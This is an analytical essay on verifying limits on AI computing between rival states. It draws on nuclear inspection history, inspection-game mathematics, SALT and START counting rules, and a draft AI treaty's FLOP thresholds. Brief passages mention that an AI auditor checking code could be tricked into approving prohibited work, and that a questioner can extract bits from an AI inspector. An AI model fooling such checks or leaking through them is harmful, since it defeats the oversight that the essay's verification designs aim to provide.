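The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided their generals were exaggerating the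 danger of inspections.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much arming the trade-off caused. The archives show that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but it is harder to show that they would have signed without that worry. Coe and Vaynman also credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, an explanation that Vaynman's later work with Volpe plays down.

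They suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it.

### South Africa's missing history

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh before deciding in November 1989 to stop. It melted down the uranium, joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared the material to the IAEA without mentioning that it came from bombs.

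To check whether South Africa had kept back any uranium, inspectors had to work out how much its enrichment plant had ever made, because weighing the declared uranium couldn't show whether there was more. Enrichment concentrates the isotope uranium-235 in one stream and leaves less of it in another, so the amount of uranium-235 entering the plant should equal the total in the two streams leaving it. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the totals didn't match, possibly because the operators had taken little care to measure the depleted stream, which they considered almost worthless. The inspectors then compared the declared output with records of electricity use, equipment failures and deliveries, and found them consistent.

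This was possible only because South Africa had kept about 15 years of records when the rules required five. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall reconstructing the plant's operations with hand calculators. They also had agencies in several countries date samples of the records to check that they weren't recent forgeries.

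The 1992 investigation still missed two nuclear test shafts that South Africa had prepared in the 1970s at a military site in the Kalahari Desert. Inspectors asked to visit the site, saw a metal building with a concrete floor, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but the report doesn't mention the shafts. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program in March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying its documents.

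The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors tested the fuller account. They traced the weapons-grade uranium to the state arms company and back, and matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the log books for each bomb. They also watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete. After they checked thousands more plant records, the gap in the uranium balance shrank to a size that ordinary measurement error could explain. The IAEA called it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were right, which is weaker than saying that nothing was missing. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that the inspectors' work on a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, continued.

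South Africa's offer of access "anytime, anyplace" was a credible signal because a state with hidden bombs would have run a serious risk by making it. The offer carried little risk for South Africa, which had already given up its weapons. The government's main remaining secret was the bomb design, so it restricted who could see the design records, and the inspectors later burned the program's papers. State B's equivalent of the plant records would be logs of what its chips had computed. If its companies deleted those logs every month, B might be unable to prove its innocence even if it wanted to.

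### West Germany and industrial espionage

West Germany had more to lose from inspections because it had a nuclear industry to protect. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a memorandum from the US State Department's intelligence bureau, describes the fear that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It also reports that some critics expected Moscow to hinder civilian projects by claiming that they served a secret bomb program. British diplomats heard similar worries about commercial espionage in five other capitals, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

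Western officials replied that a country could reject any individual inspector. They also suggested temporarily relying on inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, to which West Germany already belonged. A declassified report at the National Security Archive (1971) attributes much of the delay in concluding the treaty to problems with safeguards, and many of those problems to Euratom's special position. West Germany signed in November 1969 but made ratification depend on talks between Euratom and the IAEA, according to the note reproduced in US Embassy Bonn's *NPT* (1969). The IAEA (1973) agreed with Euratom on how they would cooperate, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

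Safeguards agreements of this period also protected secrets directly. East Germany's agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), required the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

Hughes doubted that espionage was the real issue. He thought West Germans mainly resented permanent second-class status and suspected a deal between Washington and Moscow behind their backs. He still expected the government to sign, because refusing would damage its moral standing and its relations with Eastern Europe. The Euratom arrangement solved a real problem, but it probably wasn't enough on its own. A government that cites trade secrets when it refuses to open its data centers may likewise have other reasons.

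### What AI methods prove and reveal

State B could offer evidence in four main ways.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals besides compliance | Main cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sites | How many chips are there and how they are connected | Layout, capacity and any sensitive work nearby | Inspectors' time | Usable now |
| Sharing research | What declared researchers are working on | Nearly all of a company's methods | Trade secrets and any technical lead | Proposal |
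| Rerunning samples | That declared work matches the recorded traffic | Little, if the checking site is secure | New devices, data storage and a checking site | Designs and early prototypes |
| Cryptographic or hardware proofs | One precisely stated claim | Ideally nothing | Extra computing, or chips that both sides trust | Commercial parts exist, but no system ready for a treaty |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as deployable today but labor-intensive. They also can't be continuous, so an inspector who counts the chips during a visit doesn't learn what they computed beforehand. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, aren't yet feasible.

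The most far-reaching way for a state to prove compliance is to share its research. Plan A would monitor what the chips at each site are doing, and it also calls for "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an AI evaluator, explains that anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments, while model weights and customers' data would stay protected. Outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask, and experts at rival companies could spot violations. Planned Obsolescence likes the idea but admits that it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. Publishing the best training methods would also help anyone running a secret project.

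*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. A less drastic option among them is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it into approving something prohibited.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for sampled reruns. A device on the cables between a data center and the outside world computes the hashes (digital fingerprints) that the later checks rely on. A sees only the hashes, and B sends any data for a rerun to a secure facility that doesn't show it to A. The device also rewrites message headers and evens out timing, since B could use either to send out hidden information.

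This would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their estimate excludes the checking facility and the storage B would need for all the original data.

Reruns also make power readings more informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings and the declared numerical precision alone give a monitor only a loose worst-case limit on hidden computing. Further checks, such as rerunning declared work to measure its energy use, lower that limit by about 70 percent. But this result relies on an assumption about how chips differ, which the researchers tested only on chips of the same model.

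A zero-knowledge proof would reveal the least, because it uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies the idea to proofs that a system meets its specification, which is still rare. The method suits a claim about arithmetic, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations", better than a claim like "this research is safe". *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses claims that depend on an outside judgment or measurement, and notes limits to checking them quickly even when nobody needs privacy.

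Trusted hardware is closer to practical use. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes running a language model on Microsoft's commercial cloud, using an Nvidia H100 in "confidential-computing mode", which protects data during processing. That setup used one chip in a rented machine. A treaty would need the protection to hold on thousands of chips, against a government that owns the building they are in.

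*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside such hardware. The auditor inspects private files, answers a limited number of questions and signs its verdict, much like the third party that Coe and Vaynman imagined. Because the questions are limited, a hostile questioner can extract at most about 80 bits per session, the equivalent of 80 yes-or-no answers.

The American think tank IFP judged in August 2026 that none of the technologies for verifying computing was mature, and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It proposed prizes for faster cryptographic proofs, contests in which teams try to cheat each other's systems, and a fully verifiable pilot data center. A good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier data center.

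### Sites nobody has declared

Suppose state A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that state B is cheating, made up of 4 percent at declared sites and 6 percent elsewhere. If B then proves conclusively that it is not cheating at any of its 200 declared data centers, A's estimate should fall only to 6 in 96, or about 6 percent. It should fall even less if B knew in advance that it would have to supply this proof and could have moved the work to undeclared sites.

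Proof about declared sites is also a weak costly signal for the same reason. A violator with a secret site can open all its other data centers to inspection as easily as a compliant state can. Cankaya and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, and IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for it. The technical methods help only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centers.

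Limits on research would be even harder to verify than limits on large training runs. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

B can partly close the gap by offering access to places it hasn't declared, as South Africa did. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, but none has done so.

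### Filterability

Daley uses "filterability" to mean that monitoring can show compliance without exposing other secrets. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, because the inspectors' promise to ignore everything else isn't enough.

Daley warns that better software also extracts more secrets, and this applies even to narrow reports. A series of compliance certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A could infer more by combining these with satellite images and hiring records. B also has to consider what A might learn by using future software on data it stores today.

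Some designs published earlier in 2026 meet part of this demand. Cankaya and colleagues split the light in the cable that carries hashes to A, so B gets an identical copy and can check that nothing else is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. IFP's AI inspector would give the shortest useful answer and then wipe its memory. *Agentic Witnessing* quantifies the possible leak.

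These safeguards control individual channels, but they don't prevent A from combining what it learns with information from other sources. If each of B's 200 data centers had one 80-bit session a month, A could extract up to 192,000 bits a year, about as much as a 4,000-word document. A single bit could reveal whether a site does military work. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says this research doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

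B could also reveal less by reporting less often, perhaps once a quarter. But a prohibited run could take as little as a month, and as Daley points out, evidence can't serve as a warning if it arrives after a state has trained and copied the model.

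## Inspection games and where to spend limited inspections

Inspectors are expensive and can't watch every data center all year. State A has to decide how often to inspect and which of state B's sites to visit, and B will plan around those choices. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest, in which one side has promised to follow a rule but may gain by breaking it, and the other can check only some of the time.

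Inspection-game models date from the early 1960s, when negotiators disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, works out how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys four decades of this work, which had by then spread to auditing and environmental monitoring.

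### How often to inspect

Suppose complying is worth 0 to B. Cheating gains it d if A doesn't notice and costs it b if A catches it. A inspects with probability p, and an inspection detects cheating with probability e, so the chance that A catches B is pe. Cheating is then worth

d(1 − pe) − b × pe.

B has no incentive to cheat when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ d / [e(b + d)].

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the same result as a threshold: the overall chance of detection must exceed d/(b + d) to deter B. If d is 1 and b is 4, the threshold is 20 percent. A must therefore inspect more than 20 percent of the time if its inspections never miss cheating, and more than 40 percent of the time if they miss half of it. If e is below 0.2, even constant inspection won't deter B, so A needs inspections that are more likely to detect cheating.

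A higher penalty reduces the number of inspections A needs, because B risks more each time. Raising b from 4 to 9 halves the threshold to 10 percent. In theory, A could skip nearly all inspections by threatening a severe enough penalty, but B has to believe the threat, and A may not want to wreck a valuable agreement over one data center.

Diplomats have often complained that these models treat treaty signatories as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

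Avenhaus also applies the idea to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine, and the figures in Munich were close to that. The model also predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away before the check. A data center that gets several days' notice of a visit has a similar advantage, so the e in the formula has to be the chance of detection after B has had time to prepare.

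### Why both sides act at random

If the inspector visited on a fixed timetable, the inspected state could cheat between visits. If the state always complied, the inspector would be tempted to save money by not inspecting, and the state would then want to cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, each with a probability that gives the other no reason to prefer either option.

Suppose an inspection costs A 1, a missed violation costs it 30, and a violation that it catches costs it 10, since the agreement has still failed. Catching a violation rather than missing it is therefore worth 20. If inspections detect half of all cheating, A is undecided about inspecting when B cheats with probability q, where

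20 × 0.5 × q = 1, so q = 10%.

The table shows what happens as inspections get better, with d and b still at 1 and 4.

| Chance that an inspection detects cheating (e) | How often A inspects | How often B cheats | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 3 |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1.5 |

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) models an agreement that no third party enforces and derives several "paradoxes of information." One is that the inspecting state uses its inspectors least when they are most effective. The number of visits is therefore a poor measure of a monitoring system's quality. A government that cuts its inspections after buying better sensors may be acting sensibly, though its critics at home will probably accuse it of losing interest.

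Better inspections can also make an alarm slightly less convincing. Suppose 1 percent of inspections at compliant sites set off a false alarm that does A no harm. Then 86 percent of alarms are genuine with the worst inspections in the table, but only 84 percent are with the best, because B cheats much less often.

### Announcing the odds

In this game B still cheats some of the time, even though A inspects often enough to remove any gain from cheating. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, showed that A can do better by announcing its inspection odds in advance and committing to them. B can't make a threat of its own, because it has promised to comply and can hardly declare that it will cheat.

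If an inspection detects cheating half the time, A could announce an inspection rate of 41 percent instead of 40. B would then lose a little on average by cheating, so it would comply. A's expected loss would fall from 3 to about 0.4, which is just the cost of the inspections.

A's promise to inspect is hard to keep because, once B complies, every visit looks like a waste of money. But if A starts skipping visits, B can start cheating. Maschler's solution was in effect to choose inspections with a random device whose odds both sides can check. An AI agreement could likewise publish the odds of each draw but keep the result secret until the inspectors set out. It would also need a budget that governments couldn't quietly cut after a few uneventful years.

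False alarms make compliance less attractive. If a false alarm costs B an amount f and occurs in a fraction α of inspections at compliant sites, the rate that deters B becomes

p = d / [e(b + d) − fα].

If f is 2 and α is 10 percent, the rate rises from 40 to about 43 percent. Avenhaus finds that announcing a policy helps here too. The inspector should choose and announce an alarm rule just sensitive enough to make B comply, since greater sensitivity would only produce more false alarms.

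### An inspection quota that runs out

Dresher's problem is harder because the inspected state can count the visits. Suppose A may inspect one of B's data centers once in 12 months, B needs one month to cheat there, and an inspection in that month always catches it. B can cheat safely once A has used its inspection, so A should usually hold it back. If B loses 4 when caught and gains 1 when it cheats undetected, A should use the inspection in each of the first 11 months with probability 1/16 and save it for the last month with probability 5/16.

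The general formula, as von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games*, is that an inspector with m inspections left for n periods should inspect in the current one with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m.

Here b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The inspector can use the same probabilities whether the state plans one violation or several, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its gain. This is useful because the inspector doesn't know whether the state has already cheated in an uninspected period.

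A state that plans one violation can expect a share C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m) of what it would gain without inspections. If the inspector announces its odds of inspecting, the state complies while any inspections remain, and the same formula gives the chance that they run out early and the state then cheats. The table applies the formula to the two quotas from the test-ban talks, with a penalty of 4.

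| Suspicious events in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 73% | 39% |

Seven inspections are much better than three if there are only 12 suspicious events, but if there are 50, even seven leave most of them uninspected. The penalty and the numbers of events are invented, and the calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a nuclear test, so it can't settle who was right in 1963. It does show that a quota means little unless negotiators know how many ambiguous events to expect, and dual-use computing would produce many.

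Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set how often inspections occur and use a public random draw to decide each time whether to inspect. B could then never be sure that A had no inspections left.

Concealing inspections also helps. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough check at the end of the year reveals any violation, and A can make one earlier inspection to catch it sooner. B gains more the longer it cheats before A finds out. Suppose the earlier inspection never misses a violation. If B can see it happen, A should schedule it for midyear, and B complies if the penalty exceeds half the gain from a full year of cheating. If B can't see it, A should choose the date at random, and a penalty of about 37 percent of that gain is enough. A can't hide a visit to a data center from B, but it can hide which of B's power readings it analyzes at home.

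If a visible inspection catches only half of violations, it should come earlier, a third of the way through the year, because a state that cheats from the start has a better chance of escaping detection. But the model assumes that B gains steadily from cheating, whereas a training run may be worth little until it is nearly complete. A might therefore lose nothing by inspecting late in a run, as long as it inspects before the run ends.

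### Which of 200 data centers to visit

Suppose B misuses 5 of its 200 data centers and A picks 30 to inspect at random. The chance that A visits none of the five is

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) × (166/196) = 44%.

A therefore has a 56 percent chance of visiting at least one misused center. If A has only a 50 percent chance of recognizing the misuse at each misused center it visits, its chance of finding out falls to about 32 percent. That is still above the 20 percent needed to deter B in the earlier example.

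A violator is harder to find if it uses fewer sites, but then the run takes longer. The last column below gives the number of random visits needed for a 20 percent chance of detection, if a visit to a site where misuse is occurring detects it half the time.

| Data centers misused | Time to reach the cap | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 days | 80 |
| 5 | 58 days | 18 |
| 10 | 29 days | 9 |

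The figures assume that a visit at any time of year can find traces of a run. If the evidence disappears when the run ends, nine visits spread over 12 months would probably miss a run that lasted one month. A slow run at a single site is hard to catch because there are so many places to look, while catching a fast run at ten sites mainly requires inspectors to arrive in time or to have records that B can't erase.

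Choosing sites at random wastes inspections if the sites differ in size. Suppose B's 2 million chips are spread unevenly, and the gain from cheating at a site is proportional to the number of chips there. If the penalty is 4 and inspections always detect cheating, applying the inspection formula to each size of site gives the following plan.

| Number of centers | Chips in each | Gain from cheating (d) | Inspection rate | Visits a year |
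|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 4 | 50% | 10 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 1 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 9% | 9 |

The weighted plan takes 35 visits. If A spread the same 35 evenly, each center would have a 17.5 percent chance of a visit, too low to deter cheating at the large and medium centers and higher than necessary at the small ones. Using several sites at once doesn't make cheating worthwhile under the weighted plan, because each additional site adds its own risk of a visit. If inspections detected only half of all misuse, every inspection rate would have to double, and A would have to visit all 20 of the largest centers each year.

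*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might just check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The calculation supports giving large sites priority, but not exempting the rest. A center with 10,000 chips can exceed B's cap in under a year, and B would move its prohibited work there if it knew inspectors never came.

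The right weights also depend on what inspectors can do at each site. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) combines an inspection game with a simulation of cheating at a uranium enrichment plant to divide a limited budget among inspection methods and sites. A similar simulation for data centers would need detection rates for power meters, network taps and reruns of recorded work, and for now those rates would be guesses.

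### How nuclear inspectors choose

The IAEA has faced this budget problem for decades. According to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), its inspectors took on 136 more facilities and other locations in five years. The agency wanted to stop carrying out inspections "mechanistically" and instead aim them at particular technical objectives. It now considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept.

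In most states without nuclear weapons, inspectors have to look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere. To decide where to focus, analysts list the plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They then set objectives for detecting steps along each route. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014) describes this as joint work by the group responsible for each state, which uses the results in its annual inspection plan. Most effort still goes to the sensitive stages of nuclear production, and checking declared quantities of material remains central.

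In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) sought to make the procedure more systematic. In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) applied such a method to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They draw the steps toward a weapon as a network, have a computer find every technically feasible route through it, and then solve a game in which the state chooses a route and the inspectors choose what to check.

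State B might, for example, train a prohibited model in a long run at one declared data center, in short runs at several, at an undeclared site or on computers rented abroad. If A had a 60 percent chance of catching the long run but a 5 percent chance of catching the one at the undeclared site, more visits to declared sites would achieve nothing, because B could just use the undeclared site. Some checks cover several routes at once. Tracking chip sales makes every route harder, including those A hasn't thought of, because they all need chips.

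Under tailored planning, two states with the same obligations may receive different numbers of inspections, and the state that gets more may suspect bias. After member governments raised questions in 2013, the IAEA assured them that the new approach gave it no additional rights and that it would use uniform procedures. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) tries to solve the fairness problem by basing each state's share of inspections on a calculation of what it would take to deter that state.

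The IAEA's experience is also a limited test. By 2014 it had fully tailored plans in place for only 53 states, all of which it had already judged to be using their nuclear material peacefully. An AI agreement between rivals would have to start with the difficult cases. Even in easier cases, the IAEA promises only "credible assurance" of compliance and says absolute assurance is impossible.

### Unknown payoffs, unlisted sites and disputed findings

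All these calculations treat B's gain from cheating as known. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) instead allows the inspected state to be one of several types with different preferences. The danger for A is underestimating the gain. A rate of 20 percent deters a state that gains 1 from cheating, but deterring one that gains 4 requires 50 percent. If B thought a prohibited model would give it a permanent military lead, its gain might be 100, and with the same penalty A would need a 96 percent chance of catching it. AI inspections are unlikely to come close to that, so at such stakes A would need a much larger penalty or a way to make the model less valuable to B.

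The site calculations also assume that A has a complete list. Dresher warned in 1962 that a violator might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws a sample. An undeclared data center has the same effect, because a random draw from the list can't select it.

An agreement can shorten the list or make it more reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require states to gather their AI chips in declared facilities where monitors could watch them. According to the paper, this should be straightforward to verify for large data centers, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are. National governments, under international coordination, would do much of the work on smaller ones. It also cites the START I treaty, which involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, as a precedent for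 several dozen visits a year to data centers. However, concentrating chips would let each center exceed the cap sooner. If B moved all its chips into 20 centers, A could inspect every one, but each would hold 100,000 chips and could exceed the cap in 29 days.

Baker and colleagues suggest finding what is missing from the list by checking the design of new data centers for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA, and by asking suppliers of specialized components where they have delivered them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add challenge inspections of suspected sites, like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Challenge inspections depend on a tip and should have a separate quota from random visits. Otherwise, B could use up A's inspections by making harmless sites look suspicious.

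The models also leave out disputes over findings. In von Stengel's game, the inspector catches a violation with certainty and the game ends. In practice a finding may only start an argument, as the disputes over ambiguous evidence described earlier show. Suppose B can get half of A's findings dismissed as errors and keeps its gain from cheating whenever a finding is dismissed. An inspection that detects half of all cheating then leads to punishment only a quarter of the time, and the inspection rate needed to deter B rises from 40 to 80 percent. If B can get two thirds of the findings dismissed, the chance of punishment after an inspection falls to 17 percent, and no number of inspections is enough to deter B.

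## Counting rules that stand in for facts nobody can check

State B can dispute a finding about what its chips were used for more easily than one about how many it owns. Negotiators can therefore prevent some disputes by limiting things that both sides can see. A counting rule assigns a fixed number to something observable and uses that number in place of a fact nobody can check. American and Soviet negotiators wrote such rules for missiles because a satellite could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried.

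### From launchers to warheads

SALT I avoided the problem by counting only launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from starting new silos after July 1, 1972, and allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950. Satellites could check these limits, but the count ignored warheads. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, the new Minuteman III missile was expected to raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new silos. SALT I didn't cause this growth, since the program predated the freeze, but it didn't limit it either.

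SALT II added ceilings for missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the country had also tested that type with a single warhead. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first, including at most 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, of which at most 820 could be on land. The treaty also counted every land-based launcher around the Soviet towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk toward the multiple-warhead ceilings.

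Aircraft needed a different solution, because the same airframe could be a bomber or a tanker. SALT II let a country leave an aircraft out of the bomber count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months to add such features to 31 tankers that shared a bomber's airframe. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the requirement made the two uses more distinguishable. The treaty also named one Soviet anti-submarine aircraft as exempt from the bomber count.

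START I limited warheads directly. The US Department of State's *START Treaty* allowed each side 6,000 "attributed" warheads and assigned each existing missile type a warhead count from an agreed list. A new type counted as carrying at least the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. Simulated releases counted even if the missile released nothing, so a country couldn't practice releasing ten warheads and then declare only three.

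Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft, although SALT II had allowed up to 20 such missiles on each. Bombers with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each.

New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and counted the actual number on each missile, which inspectors could check during ten visits a year. "Now we will be able to look inside the missiles", the arms control analyst Tom Collina said in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010). But every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead. Kristensen (2010), who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, reported the American explanation that Russia had refused inspections of the storage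 bunkers at its bomber bases. That explains why the number was arbitrary but not why it was so low, since, as Kristensen pointed out, the treaty could have counted 10 or 12 per bomber without any inspections.

### An attributed total and a real load

The table applies the START I and New START rules to American forces of about 2010.

| Forces | START I count | New START count | Real load |
|---|---|---|---|
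| 288 submarine missiles | 2,304 | About 1,152 | About 1,152 |
| 22 B-52 bombers at one base | 220 | 22 | Normally none on board, with room for up to 440 |

START I attributed eight warheads to each Trident D-5 submarine missile, although by 2010 most carried fewer, according to the Arms Control Association. The real average was about four, based on estimates in the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, so the START I rule would have counted about twice as many warheads as the missiles carried.

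The bomber rule can count too few warheads or too many. If weapons stored at the base count as deployed, New START's figure of 22 is far too low, since Kristensen thought a base like this might hold hundreds. He estimated that the rule left out about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones. If only loaded weapons count, 22 is too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* compares an official American total of 1,538 with about 1,450 warheads on missiles. The official total is higher because it also counts warheads for bombers, which don't normally carry any.

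### What the rules achieved and what they cost

A counting rule shifts a dispute from intentions to objects. Under SALT II, the United States needed only the silo and the test record to count a Soviet missile as carrying several warheads, and didn't have to prove that the particular missile did. Even a truthful Soviet reply that it had just one warhead would not have changed the count. The same approach can remove much of a violator's plausible deniability, because an innocent explanation has no bearing on whether the rule was broken.

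Counting rules work only if both sides accept the definitions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the American delegation announced its own definition and said it expected Moscow to take it into account. That gave the United States grounds to complain about a large new missile, but no agreed rule to cite.

Counting rules also include innocent items. The first New START figures appear to have included 144 American bombers, of which only about 60 had nuclear missions. The others still had some nuclear equipment installed. The rules can miss real weapons too, as they missed the bombers' stored weapons.

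States also rearrange their forces to suit the counting rule. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases, and over the following years it moved many of them to central storage. Under New START, their location no longer affected the count. Kristensen argued that this change removed the incentive to reduce bomber weapons further and left room under the ceiling for more warheads on missiles.

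### The limits in the draft AI treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this method to computing. It counts hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Limit | Rule | What it stands for | How a monitor could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it | A model capable enough to be dangerous | Advance reports, work records, meters and reruns |
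| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it | A large improvement to a model that already exists | The same methods, but the work looks more like inference |
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors | A model worth examining | The same methods, with inspectors on site |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | The ability to train a prohibited model in a reasonable time | Chip sales, inspections and informants |

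Under the draft, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so State B could not defend such a run by saying that it was for weather forecasting. Exceptions partly undo this presumption, because the treaty's technical body could authorize larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety tests, and would then have to judge what a run was really for.

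*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains the choices. Like most proposals, theirs uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would need, so they chose a figure well below the frontier. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as many operations to train.

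The separate limit on further training exists because developers have already published the parameters of many powerful models. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

A low limit is safer if the monitor can enforce it, but much harder to enforce. One of state B's 10,000-chip data centers would need 290 days to reach the 10^26 cap used so far, but only about three days to reach 10^24. Under the lower cap, B's work records would have to account for 99.996 percent of its computing, instead of 99.6 percent, to leave too little for a prohibited run. MIRI acknowledges that larger runs are easier to notice but gives this little weight.

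The cluster rule is meant to make the training limits enforceable by leaving only slow machines unmonitored. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10^23 in 73 days, so an unregistered cluster could break the 10^23 limit on further training much more easily than the 10^24 limit on new models. Such a cluster would also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect monitors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI says a cluster of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

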